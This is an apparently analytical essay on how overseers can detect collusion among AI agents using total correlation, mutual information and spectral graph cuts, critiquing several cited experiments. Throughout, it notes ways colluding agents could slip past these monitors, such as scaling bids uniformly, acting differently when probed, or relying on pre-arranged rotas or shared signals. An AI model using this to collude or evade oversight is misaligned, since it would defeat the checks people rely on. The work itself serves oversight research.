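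A cartel can also pass the test. If all the firms work out their honest bids and multiply them by 1.1, the bids stay independent given costs, and the cartel satisfies every condition in the paper. Bajari and Ye knew of no documented cartel whose phony bids had passed both tests, but agents that can read the literature on cartel detection may be more careful. Bajari and Ye also prove that if the observed cost factors never vary, competition can't be distinguished from a cartel of some of the firms, so an overseer has to see the agents under different conditions to tell them apart.

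The assumption of independent private costs is hard to defend for AI agents. Two instances of one model that estimate their costs from the same documents will tend to make the same errors, which no list of distances and workloads will capture. Shared prompts, news feeds and software tools are other causes of dependence that the overseer may not have recorded.

### Changing one agent and watching the others

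An overseer who controls the system can intervene, which economists studying old auction records can't do. Suppose agents A and B each buy half of the time and make the same choice in 82% of rounds, which gives 0.32 bits of total correlation. Both agents may be following the same market signal with 90% accuracy, or A may be trading at random while B imitates it 82% of the time. Both explanations give the same joint distribution of choices, so observing more choices made in the same round can't distinguish them.

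Now the overseer replaces each of A's choices with the result of a private coin toss. If both agents were following the signal, B keeps following it, so the two match in only half of the rounds and the mutual information falls to 0. If B was imitating A, they still match in 82% of rounds and the mutual information stays at 0.32 bits. The tosses are independent of the market, the agents' model and their prompts, so any correlation between the tosses and B's choices must come through A. The overseer doesn't need a complete list of shared causes, which is the main advantage over conditioning.

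A gentler version changes A's input, such as by giving it a different cost report in randomly chosen rounds, and lets A choose how to respond. Giving every agent its own independent input would remove the shared cause. The overseer can also replace A's partner and check whether the coordination continues. It should continue if it comes from a habit of the underlying model, but not if it comes from an agreement between the original two agents.

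Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments show why such controls matter. Some agents saw their teammates' answers before revising their own, and others revised without seeing any. After three rounds on the main set of questions, the errors of the two groups differed by 0.008 orders of magnitude, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The agents that saw answers had improved slightly, and without the second group one might have credited the discussion for this.

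Interventions can miss collusion. Sellers that follow a rota agreed in advance don't need to watch each other, so B will keep to its turn whatever the overseer does to A's prices. Changing prices in a live market also costs money, and an agent that notices something odd may behave differently during the test. Even if B does react, it isn't necessarily colluding. A seller may be allowed to respond to a rival's public price, and a good teammate will pick up a job that another agent has dropped. B's reaction shows that A influences it, but the overseer still has to check whether the rules allow that influence.

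## Different group structures with the same total correlation

An overseer needs a reason to suspect A and B in particular before replacing A's choices with coin tosses and watching B. The group's total correlation isn't enough to single them out, because very different groups can have exactly the same value.

### Four agents and two values

Suppose four agents each choose between 0 and 1, and each agent's log on its own looks like fair coin tosses. The individual entropies always add up to 4 bits, so the total correlation depends only on the joint entropy.

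| Structure of the group | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Pairwise sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copying pair, two independent agents | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The number of agents choosing 1 is always even | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two separate copying pairs | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Three copying agents, one independent agent | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

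The joint entropy in bits equals the number of independent coin tosses. With one copying pair, there are three tosses, one for the pair and one for each of the other two agents. With two separate pairs, there are two. Three copying agents and an independent one also have two tosses, but the three copiers form three pairs that each share 1 bit, so the pairwise sum is 3 bits.

The second row follows a parity rule, which extends the "differ" rule to four agents. Three agents toss coins, and the fourth picks whatever makes the number of 1s even. The joint entropy is 3 bits, one for each toss. Any three of the agents produce all eight combinations equally often, so no pair or trio shows any dependence. If the rule switched between "even" and "odd" at random, so that the parity carried a message, all four choices would be independent and the total correlation would fall to 0.

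Many more groups have a total correlation of 1 bit. Four agents have 11 subgroups of two or more, and a rule that keeps the number of 1s in any one subgroup always even, or always odd, produces 1 bit. This gives 22 different joint distributions, not counting combinations of weaker links that also add up to 1 bit. For a pair, "always even" means that the two agents agree, and "always odd" means that they oppose each other. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, use the opposing pair as their first example and also get 1 bit.

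Suppose the four agents vote on changes to shared software, and a change needs three votes. If three agents copy one another, their shared choice decides every result, and the fourth agent's vote has no effect. If the agents form two separate pairs, neither pair can pass a change without the other. The total correlation is 2 bits in both cases. To respond sensibly, the overseer would need to know which agents depend on one another, whether they form one group or several, and whether they match or oppose each other.

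### Weak links everywhere or one strong link

The same problem arises with prices and other continuous records. If the agents' prices have a joint normal distribution and every two agents have the same correlation ρ, the determinant in the formula for total correlation has a simple form:

TC = −½ log₂ [(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)].

For ten agents with pairwise correlations of 0.1, the determinant of the correlation matrix is 0.9⁹ × 1.9 = 0.736, and the total correlation is 0.22 bits. If instead eight of the ten agents are independent of all the others and the remaining two have a correlation of 0.51 with each other, the determinant is 1 − 0.51² = 0.74, and the total correlation is again 0.22 bits.

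With 200 rounds, the measured correlation between two independent agents typically differs from zero by about 0.07. An overseer who checked pairs would easily notice a correlation of 0.51, but one of 0.1 would not stand out in any single pair.

The weak links can still do more damage. If each price has a variance of 1, the sum of ten independent prices has a variance of 10. With the one strong link, the variance of the sum is about 11, and with the 45 weak links it is 19. An overseer worried about a secret deal would care more about the strong link, and one worried about the whole market moving at once, more about the weak ones.

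Weak correlations between pairs of nerve cells can have a large joint effect. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while showing it films of natural scenes. Nine in ten of the pairwise correlations were between −0.02 and 0.1, so most pairs looked nearly independent. Yet ten cells fired within the same 20 milliseconds several times a minute, which independent cells would do about once every three weeks. In groups of ten cells, a model that used only the cells' firing rates and pairwise correlations accounted for about 90% of the total correlation. Most of the dependence therefore came from many weak pairwise links rather than from interactions among three or more cells.

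### How the background grows with the group

If the group grows from ten agents to 100 and the correlation between each pair stays at 0.1, the total correlation rises about 26-fold, from 0.22 to 5.8 bits, although no two agents have become more alike. The number of pairs rises from 45 to 4,950, and each added agent has more of the others to depend on.

A copying pair is easy to miss when all the agents are weakly correlated. If two agents choose between two options and copy each other perfectly, their copying adds at most 1 bit to the total correlation. A rise in the common correlation among all the agents from 0.10 to 0.114 would add the same amount, perhaps because that week's news gave them all a little more to react to.

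Estimation bias makes this worse. By the rule from the section on limited data, 4,950 pairs of agents and 5,000 rounds give an upward bias of about 0.7 bits, which is most of what the copying pair would contribute. The overseer can correct for the bias, but an alarm threshold chosen for a team of ten would still be useless for a market of 100.

### Dividing by the number of agents or by the maximum

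Two ways of normalizing the value suggest themselves. The overseer can divide total correlation by the number of agents, or by the highest value the agents could have reached. Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, take the second approach:

TC* = TC / [H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − max H(Xᵢ)].

The denominator is the upper limit from the first section, so the result lies between 0 and 1. (Yu and colleagues combine the formula with their own way of estimating entropy; the values below use ordinary entropy.)

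| Group | Total correlation | Per agent | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, one copying pair | 1 bit | 0.25 bits | 0.33 |
| 4 agents, parity rule | 1 bit | 0.25 bits | 0.33 |
| 4 agents, two copying pairs | 2 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.67 |
| 100 agents, fifty copying pairs | 50 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.51 |
| 100 agents, one copying pair | 1 bit | 0.01 bits | 0.01 |
| 10 agents that all deviate together in 1% of rounds | 0.73 bits | 0.07 bits | 1 |

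Dividing total correlation by the number of agents makes repeated structures comparable. Two pairs among four agents and fifty pairs among a hundred both come to 0.5 bits per agent. But it does not remove the effect of size when every agent depends weakly on every other. With correlations of 0.1, the value per agent is 0.022 bits for ten agents and 0.058 for a hundred. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (2024) reports a similar failure for the redundant, unique and synergistic parts of mutual information. Dividing these parts by the total mutual information didn't make systems comparable, because they don't all grow in proportion to it.

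Dividing total correlation by the number of agents also makes the result fall as independent agents join a group with a copying pair, even though the raw total stays the same. The pair contributes 0.25 bits per agent in a group of four and 0.01 in a group of a hundred.

Dividing by the maximum helps most with agents that rarely vary. The ten agents in the last row of the table follow one another perfectly, and their share of the maximum is 1, although their raw total correlation is only 0.73 bits. The share is also 1 for the cartel whose four members all followed one signal, whether they collude in half of the rounds or in 99% of them. If they collude in every round, the share is 0/0, so the measure still can't detect a fixed price.

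Because of this sensitivity, a single coincidence can produce the maximum share. If two agents each deviate only once in 200 rounds, and in the same round, their estimated share is 1. The division also does not remove bias. For ten independent agents with fair binary choices and 200 rounds, the average estimate is about 0.28 of the maximum.

For continuous records there may be no maximum to divide by. Nagel, Diez and Stock (2024) point out in *Accurate estimation of the normalized mutual information of multidimensional data* that we then can't tell whether a mutual information of 0.4 is low or high. They propose a normalized version for two variables, based on a different way of estimating entropy.

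Neither division distinguishes the copying pair from the parity rule, or the two pairs from the three copying agents. Every group in the four-agent table has the same number of agents and the same individual entropies, so any correction based only on those quantities changes all four values by the same factor.

### Two groups that most measures cannot separate

A second measure can distinguish groups that have the same total correlation. The four-agent table has two such ties, and the pairwise sum and dual total correlation each break both. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the sum of the uncertainties that remain about each agent once the choices of all the others are known. In the first tie, it is 1 bit for the single copying pair and 3 bits for the parity rule. In the second, it is 2 bits for the two pairs and 1 bit for the three copying agents.

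James and Crutchfield (2017), in *Multivariate Dependence beyond Shannon Information*, constructed two distributions for which this fails. In each of them, three variables have four possible values, and eight combinations occur with probability 1/8 each. James and Crutchfield call one distribution dyadic, because they built it from links between two variables, and the other triadic, because they built it from links among all three. With agents A, B and C, the combinations are:

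| Dyadic: A, B, C | Triadic: A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 1 |

The rules are easier to see if each option combines two decisions. Suppose the agents are sellers, and 0 means a low price with slow delivery, 1 a low price with fast delivery, 2 a high price with slow delivery, and 3 a high price with fast delivery.

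In the dyadic group, B delivers fast exactly when A charges a high price, C delivers fast exactly when B charges a high price, and A delivers fast exactly when C charges a high price. Each of these three separate arrangements involves only two sellers. In the triadic group, all three sellers follow one common delivery signal, so they always deliver at the same speed. Their prices follow a rule that involves all three sellers together, under which the number charging a high price is always even.

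In both groups, each agent has an entropy of 2 bits, any two agents have a joint entropy of 3 bits, and all three together also have 3 bits. The total correlation is therefore 6 − 3 = 3 bits. Each pair shares 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, so the pairwise sum is also 3 bits. The dual total correlation is 3 bits and the interaction information is 0. No standard Shannon quantity for these three variables can distinguish the groups, because each is calculated by adding and subtracting the same seven entropies. Removing an agent doesn't distinguish them either, since the remaining two share 1 bit in both groups.

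James and Crutchfield tried more than two dozen measures, and only five distinguished the groups. Measures of influence over time, such as transfer entropy, can't distinguish two-way from three-way links because they too are built from conditional mutual information. In an earlier version of the paper, James and Crutchfield (2016) also ran ten standard algorithms that infer a network of dependencies from data. With default settings, all ten returned three unconnected variables for both groups.

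If price and delivery were recorded in separate columns, the overseer could tell the two groups apart by comparing individual pairs of columns. In the dyadic group, three separate pairs match, while in the triadic group, the three delivery columns all match one another. The total correlation, the dual total correlation and the pairwise sum over the six columns would still be 3 bits each in both groups. The overseer can make this comparison only if they know how to split the options, which is harder when the options are free text or tool calls.

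Standard measures can miss the rules of larger groups in the same way. James and Crutchfield combine a parity rule for four variables with a second distribution that cancels the rule's effect on these measures. In a record of four agents built this way, each agent would have 3 bits of entropy and the group would have a joint entropy of 6 bits, so the total correlation would be 6 bits. Four agents with a separate 1-bit link between each pair would have exactly the same entropies. These are deliberate constructions, and James and Crutchfield report no observed system that behaves like them. The ties in the four-agent table, by contrast, require only that agents copy one another.

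### Measures that separate the two

Gács–Körner common information, one of the five successful measures, is the entropy of the most detailed signal that an overseer could work out with certainty from any one agent's log. In the triadic group that signal is the delivery speed, so the value is 1 bit, while the dyadic group has no such signal, so the value is 0. However, the triadic value would also drop to 0 if each agent even occasionally got the delivery speed wrong, because the overseer could no longer be certain of it from a single log.

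Intrinsic mutual information is the dependence that remains between two agents after the overseer accounts for the third agent's log, discarding or blurring whatever parts of it make the remaining dependence as small as possible. It is 1 bit for the dyadic group, because the link between A and B has nothing to do with C. It is 0 for the triadic group, because C's delivery speed alone accounts for everything that A and B share. A refinement called reduced intrinsic mutual information gives the same values.

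Connected information divides total correlation by the size of the subgroups needed to explain it. *Network information and connected correlations*, by Schneidman, Still and colleagues, defines it using the highest entropy a group could have given only the joint behaviour of every pair, then of every trio, and so on. The reductions in this maximum at each step add up to the total correlation. Pairs account for all 3 bits in the dyadic group but only 2 in the triadic group, where the last bit appears only when all three agents are considered together.

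Connected information also separates the copying pair from the parity rule in the four-agent table, since the parity rule's 1 bit appears only at the level of four agents. But it cannot separate two copying pairs from three copying agents, because both have 2 bits of total correlation, all at the level of pairs. *Multivariate dependence and genetic networks inference* (2010) notes that the method assigns bits to a size of interaction rather than to particular variables.

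The fifth measure, partial information decomposition, treats two agents as sources and the third as a target, and divides the information the sources provide about the target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. In the dyadic group, each source contributes 1 unique bit. In the triadic group, 1 bit is redundant and 1 is synergistic. These values depend on the definition of redundancy, and under the original definition both groups have 1 redundant and 1 synergistic bit. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed decomposition for groups of any size. James and Crutchfield object to having to divide variables into inputs and outputs, which would be arbitrary for three sellers in one market.

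Researchers have since found other ways to distinguish the two distributions. *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy* (Down and Mediano, 2024) splits entropy into much smaller pieces, one for each set of two or more outcomes. The sum of certain pieces is 0 for the dyadic distribution and 1 for the triadic. But four agents with two options each already have 65,519 pieces, and for ten such agents the number of pieces has 309 digits.

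*Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) compares the probabilities of particular combinations instead of averaging over all of them. Its three-way interaction is 0 for the dyadic distribution and strongly negative for the triadic distribution. Because the calculation uses logarithms of probabilities, combinations that never occur must be assigned a small positive probability. The value assigned affects the size of the triadic result but not its sign.

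Even a correct finding of synergy doesn't prove that three agents follow a three-way rule. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* gives the example of three magnetic spins, each of which tends to point the opposite way from its neighbours. Three agents behave similarly if they choose between two servers and each prefers a server the others aren't using. At least two of them must share a server, so suppose the six arrangements that use both servers are equally likely and the other two never occur. The agents' total correlation is then 0.42 bits, and their pairwise sum is 0.25 bits. The remaining 0.17 bits are synergy, although each agent is only trying to avoid each of the others individually.

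## An experiment on trained agents: how much dependence versus which agents

Since total correlation can't single out A and B, an overseer might first look for the boundary between groups and then measure the dependence. Berg, Schneider and Bailey took this approach in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (May 2026). They object that total correlation doesn't show where a coalition lies, meaning a subset of agents more closely tied to one another than to the rest. Their method divides the agents into two sides by comparing their hidden states. They also compared the method with a single number other than total correlation.

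### From hidden states to a cut

The method has five steps:

1. Record the hidden state of every agent over many episodes.
2. For each pair of agents, estimate the mutual information between their hidden states and enter it in a square table M, with zeros on the diagonal.
3. Treat M as a graph in which every two agents have a link, weighted by their mutual information.
4. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each agent's links.
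5. Find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue. Agents with positive entries go on one side and agents with negative entries on the other.

An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per agent, that L only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Four agents are enough to see how the cut works. Suppose their mutual informations, in bits, are as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
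|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each row of M adds up to 1, so D is the identity matrix and L = I − M. Applying L to the list (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1 − (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.4 for agent A, and 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 for B, C and D. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.4. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, but its eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every agent the same value, so it doesn't separate them. The other two eigenvalues are both 1.8. This makes 0.4 the second-smallest, so the cut puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other.

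*When Wholes Resist Decomposition* (Bailey and Schneider, 2026) had earlier defined a statistic for such cuts, the share of the pairwise sum that crosses from one side to the other. In the example, the four weak links add up to 0.4 of the 2.0 bits, so the share is 20%.

Severing as little mutual information as possible often cuts off just one agent. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) explains the normalized cut, which counters this by dividing the severed weight by the total link weight of each side and adding the two results. Separating A and B from C and D gives 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4, while cutting off A alone gives 1/1 + 1/3 = 1.33. Finding the best normalized cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large graph. The problem becomes easy if each agent can be assigned any number instead of one of two labels, and the second eigenvector is then the exact solution. The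 signs of these numbers divide the agents into two sides, but the split is not guaranteed to be close to the best one. The tutorial describes ladder-shaped graphs that can be split by severing two links, but on which a close relative of this method severs a number of links that grows with the ladder's length.

A small team doesn't need the approximation. Twelve agents can be divided in two in only 2,047 ways, and a computer can calculate the normalized cut for all of them. *Information integration in large brain networks* (Toker and Sommer, 2019) checked a similar method against exhaustive search. In simulated networks of 14 to 16 nodes, a spectral cut based on correlations found exactly the split across which the network carries the least information over time. Their measure takes more computation than the normalized cut, and exhaustive search for it becomes infeasible beyond about 20 nodes,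 so the eigenvector saves work in larger groups.

The entries of M in Berg and colleagues' experiments are crude estimates of the mutual information between agents' hidden states. For each pair of trained agents, they sampled eight artificial neurons per agent, sorted each neuron's activation into eight bins, estimated the mutual information between single neurons, and averaged the results. This average would miss a link that appears only in combinations of neurons. The estimates are also biased upward. With 150 episodes and 64 joint cells, the estimate for two unrelated neurons that filled their bins evenly would be about a quarter of a bit. The bias is similar for every pair, so it doesn't favour any particular cut, but it makes strong and weak links look more alike.

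### Twelve trained agents

Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely. The agents were in three groups of four, each made up of two sub-pairs. Agents in the same group received information about a common target, while agents in different groups shared no information. By episode 5,000, all members of a group chose the same action in more than 95% of episodes. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers computed M and cut the graph, then cut each side again. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

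A two-way cut can't separate three groups, so Berg and colleagues counted the first cut as clean if it kept every group whole. The first cut was clean in four of the five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, since only 3 of the 2,047 possible splits keep all three groups whole.

The method recovered all six sub-pairs in every run, but the criterion was lenient. A sub-pair counted as recovered if its two members ended up on the same side of the second cut. After a clean first cut, one side still holds two groups of four. If the second cut simply separates those groups, all four of their sub-pairs count as recovered, whether or not the hidden states show any sub-pair structure. Only the two sub-pairs in the group that was already alone test whether the method can detect that structure. The perfect score also seems inconsistent with the fifth run,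 in which the first cut must have separated the misplaced agent from its partner.

In a second experiment, agents 2 and 4 swapped groups at episode 10,000 and had to learn to coordinate with new partners. The average reward dipped and then returned to its old level, but the mutual information changed permanently. Agents 2 and 4 each came to share more information with their new group than with their old one, and the cuts matched the new groups in all five runs.

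Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can follow a reorganization when observable behaviour gives no lasting sign of it. But average reward is a very coarse summary of behaviour. Members of a group chose the same action in nearly every episode, so a log of actions should have shown agent 2 matching one set of partners before the swap and another afterwards. To show that hidden states reveal something that behaviour doesn't, they would have needed to compute the same table from the actions and find that the cut failed.

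### Four names in a prompt

For the experiments with a language model, Berg and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model with 28 layers, prompts about four people called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. They recorded the hidden state at each name in layer 14, halfway through the model, and treated the four positions as four agents, so the experiments involved no interacting agents. Each condition had five runs of 200 paraphrased prompts. The researchers shuffled which name filled which role and which team came first, so that neither a particular name nor team order could determine the cut.

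When the prompts described two separate teams, the cut matched the teams in all five runs. When all four people formed one team, the cut matched that same split in only one run, which is consistent with chance. After the prompts described a reassignment, the cut matched the new teams every time. It also matched the teams in all five runs when the prompts never mentioned teams and only described who worked with whom, as in "Alice handed the report to Bob".

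The cut was consistent between runs, but Berg and colleagues report that mutual information within the teams was, on average, only 1.086 times that between them. At that ratio, 65% of the pairwise sum crosses the boundary between the teams, compared with 67% if all six pairs had the same value. The eigenvector does not show how close this is to no structure. In the four-agent example, it would still be (1, 1, −1, −1) if the strong links were 0.36 bits and the weak ones 0.33. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are modest and attribute the strong test statistics to how little the cut varied between runs.

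The consistency could also come from where the names appear in the text. The example prompts put teammates next to each other, as in "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob. Team Beta consists of Carol and Dave." Nearby words share most of their context, so their hidden states may vary together across paraphrases even if the model represents nothing about teams. Changing the names or the order of the teams still leaves teammates side by side. A better test would first state that the first and third people form a team, and then list all four names in a row. The statement has to come first because the model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "Alice" can't reflect anything that follows.

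### The comparison with a single number

Berg and colleagues used three kinds of prompts to test whether a single number would have worked as well. In the first, the team labels matched the described work. In the second, the labels put Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave, but the text described Alice working closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone. The third described the same work without labels. They added up the mutual information of all six pairs and compared the total with the ratio of mutual information within and between teams.

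| Prompts | Pairwise sum | Ratio for the labelled teams | Ratio for the described work | Split found in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and work agree | 3.59 | 1.16 | 0.98 | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave |
| Labels and work conflict | 3.49 | 1.15 | 0.98 | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave |
| Work only | 3.81 | 0.93 | 1.19 | Alice, Carol / Bob, Dave |

The totals differ by less than 10%, but the split changes completely without the labels. Berg and colleagues conclude that the total shows how much dependence there is but not which agents share it.

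This conclusion is correct and also holds for total correlation, but it can be shown without an experiment. Neither number depends on the order of the agents, so exchanging two agents' columns leaves both unchanged. If B and C trade places in the four-agent example, the pairwise sum is still 2.0 bits and the total correlation is also unchanged, but the cut moves from A and B against C and D to A and C against B and D. No number with this symmetry can identify the members of a coalition. The experiment adds a case in a real language model where the total happened to stay almost constant.

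The last row of the table also shows a weakness of the two-way cut, which has to put everyone on one side or the other. Bob and Dave worked alone but ended up on the same side, so an overseer who read both sides as coalitions would have accused them of working together, although no connection between them is described.

A single number does sometimes differ between conditions. The pairwise sum was 2.58 for the prompts about two teams and 1.13 for those about one. Berg and colleagues attribute the gap to the longer wording of the two-team prompts, and their other results support this. The sum was 3.59 for the prompts in which labels and work agreed, although these described the same kind of two-team structure as the prompts that scored 2.58. Most of the 1.13 could be estimation bias rather than dependence, whether the sums are in bits or nats. With 200 prompts and eight equally filled bins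 per neuron, estimates for unrelated activations would average about 0.20 bits, or 0.14 nats, per pair, and the six pairs in the one-team condition averaged 0.19.

When Berg and colleagues return to these two conditions, they give the within/across ratio for the two-team prompts as 1.16 instead of 1.086. They also report 1.16 for the prompts in which labels and work agreed, so the figure may have come from the wrong row. Correcting it would matter little for the argument, since the share of the pairwise sum that crosses the boundary is 63% at a ratio of 1.16 and 65% at 1.086.

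### The pairwise sum is not total correlation

Berg and colleagues defined total correlation but tested the pairwise sum, and the two can lead to different conclusions about the same agents. Suppose twelve agents make fair binary choices. In the first case, four of them copy one another and the other eight are independent. In the second, the agents form six independent pairs, and the two agents in each pair copy each other. The pairwise sum is 6 bits in both cases, but the total correlation is 3 bits in the first and 6 bits in the second. A failure of the pairwise sum therefore doesn't show that total correlation would have failed on the same data.

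The parity rule from the previous section separates the two measures more sharply, with a total correlation of 1 bit and a pairwise sum of 0. The cut fails here along with the pairwise sum, because every entry of M is zero and the graph has no links to cut. In practice, estimation errors would fill M with small positive values, and the method would return a split determined by noise. *Info-Clustering* (Chan, Al-Bashabsheh and colleagues, 2016) makes the same objection to an earlier method that grouped genes by pairwise mutual information, and proposes a measure defined for whole sets of variables instead.

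Nobody knows how much dependence of this kind the hidden states of AI agents contain. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated random distributions and fitted models with only pairwise interactions to them. The models matched the original averages and pairwise statistics to within about 1%, but they consistently underestimated synergy, and by more as the number of variables grew. Random distributions are a poor guide to agents that share a model and a prompt, because such agents are more likely to repeat one another's information. Liardi and colleagues leave open whether synergy is as common in real systems.

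An overseer who has already computed M can use it to get a lower bound on total correlation without further measurements. Of all the sets of links that connect every agent without forming a loop, the overseer picks the one with the largest sum, and that sum is the bound. *Measuring Shared Information and Coordinated Activity in Neuronal Networks* uses this bound, which goes back to Chow and Liu. In the four-agent example, the two strong links and any one weak link give 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7 bits, so the total correlation is at least 1.7 bits. For four agents that all copy one another, three links of 1 bit give a bound of 3 bits, which equals the total correlation. Under the parity rule, the bound is 0, which is correct but uninformative. The bound applies to the true mutual informations, so the overseer has to remove the estimation bias first.

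### Agreement under independent inputs

Berg and colleagues wanted to show that their method responds to more than similar behaviour. They divided another twelve agents into three groups and gave each group a fixed random rule for turning a list of eight numbers into one of four actions. Each agent learned its group's rule separately, with no messages, shared parameters or joint rewards. Given the same input, members of a group then chose the same action 98.4% of the time.

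To measure the hidden states, Berg and colleagues gave every agent its own random input. Mutual information was nearly the same for all pairs of agents (the ratio of within-group to across-group values was 1.01), and the cut isolated none of the groups. Two standard clustering methods applied to the agents' actions recovered all three groups perfectly. The researchers count this result as a false alarm that the hidden-state method avoided.

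But the behavioural methods used actions recorded under shared inputs, so two things changed at once.

| What the researchers compared | Same input for all agents | Separate random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | All three groups found | Not reported |
| Hidden states | Clear groups in the mutual information | No groups found |

The missing result is easy to predict. If an agent receives no messages, its action and hidden state depend only on its own input and any randomness. When the inputs are independent, the actions are too, so clustering them would also find no real groups. With shared inputs, both the actions and the hidden states show the groups. The difference came from the inputs, so the experiment gives no reason to think that hidden states are better than actions at avoiding false alarms.

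For the same reason, only estimation error could have made the hidden-state method fail this control. The true mutual information between any two agents was zero by construction, whatever they had learned. The result shows that the method doesn't find false groups when the hidden states are independent. That was worth checking, but it is a much weaker claim than that of Berg and colleagues, who describe the result as evidence that the method measures genuine coupling.

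In the positive experiments, agents in the same group received information about the same target, so their inputs weren't separate. Like the traders who followed one market signal, agents that store the same target in their hidden states are dependent even if they have never met or trained together. The groups that Berg and colleagues recovered could therefore reflect which agents received which target. This could also explain the swap, provided agents 2 and 4 began to receive their new groups' targets.

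One check would be to compute M before training. If untrained agents with the same targets already show the three groups, coordination contributed little to the result. Another would be to train every agent separately, as in the control, but give each group a common target during measurement. If the jointly trained groups showed more dependence than these separately trained ones, that would be evidence that training together had increased it.

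Using separate inputs everywhere can also hide collusion. Suppose two sellers learn together to raise their prices whenever a shared report shows high demand. If the overseer gives each seller a separate, independent report, their prices and hidden states become independent, although each seller still follows the collusive rule. Separate inputs are a good test for communication during the measurement, since a message from one agent could then create dependence that the inputs can't explain, but they can't rule out collusion established beforehand.

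### A screen for closer inspection

Berg and colleagues present their method as a way to choose groups for further checks, not as a detector of collusion or intent. They acknowledge that pairwise links can miss higher-order dependence, and that mutual information can't distinguish interaction from a common input. Their language-model experiments used one small model, one layer and four names in templated prompts, and they do not claim that a single model contains coalitions in the same sense as a group of agents. They suggest testing larger models whose instances exchange messages, including agents that deliberately conceal a coalition.

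Even as a screen, the cut becomes unreliable when all the links are about equally strong. Bailey and Schneider simulated 50 unconnected oscillators and, separately, 50 in perfect synchrony. The share of mutual information crossing the cut did not settle at a meaningful value in either case. With perfect synchrony, many splits are equally good, so small numerical differences determine which one the method returns. If every pair of agents has the same mutual information, 625 of the 1,225 links (51%) cross an even split of 50 agents, whether each link has a thousandth of a bit or several bits.

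An overseer who finds no stable cut therefore still has to find out whether the agents are unrelated or all acting as one. Total correlation can distinguish the two cases, provided the shared behaviour varies.

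## Finding which agents are tied together, and how

A high total correlation shows that some agents depend on one another, and the same log can help the overseer find out which. It makes sense to start with checks that take only a few more calculations, because more thorough checks soon need more data than most logs contain.

### Testing a suspected grouping

Often the overseer already suspects a grouping, such as agents with the same operator or the same private channel. Total correlation divides exactly into a part within the groups and a part between them:

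TC(all agents) = TC(G₁) + … + TC(Gₘ) + TC between G₁, …, Gₘ,

where the last term treats each group as a single agent whose choice is the combination of its members' choices. The formula holds for any grouping, because each group's joint entropy appears once with a minus sign, in the group's own term, and once with a plus sign, in the last term. Kraskov, Stögbauer and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Clustering Using Mutual Information*, call this the grouping property. A split into two groups takes only two more estimates, one for each group. Whatever remains of the total is the mutual information between them.

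Suppose A and B copy each other, and so do C and D, for a total correlation of 2 bits.

| Split | Within the groups | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, B / C, D | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| A, C / B, D | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A / B, C, D | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The right split leaves 0 bits of total correlation between the groups. But under the four-agent parity rule, any three agents are independent, so every split into two groups gives 0 bits within the groups and 1 bit between them. The overseer then has to treat all four agents as one group.

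An overseer who doesn't already suspect a particular grouping could look for the split with the least dependence between its two sides. But 20 agents can be split in two in 524,287 ways, and the split with the least dependence can be misleading. If ten agents' prices all have pairwise correlations of 0.1, the dependence between one agent and the other nine is 0.04 bits, while the dependence between two groups of five is 0.10 bits. The search would therefore single out one agent even though all ten are alike. Looking for the group with the highest total correlation doesn't work either because, as Chan and colleagues note, total correlation never falls as agents are added, so no group can score higher than the whole population. They point to a normalized version that gives useful groups, nested inside one another.

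Kraskov and colleagues build groups from the bottom up by joining the two closest agents, treating them as one, recomputing the mutual informations and repeating. For 20 agents this takes 361 estimates. They tried it on a pregnant woman's heart recording, separated into 24 components, and got one large cluster for the mother's heartbeat and another for the child's. To measure closeness, they divided the mutual information between two clusters by the total number of components in both, so that large clusters would not seem close merely because they contain more information. But the method starts from pairs, so chance determines its first steps when the agents follow a parity rule.

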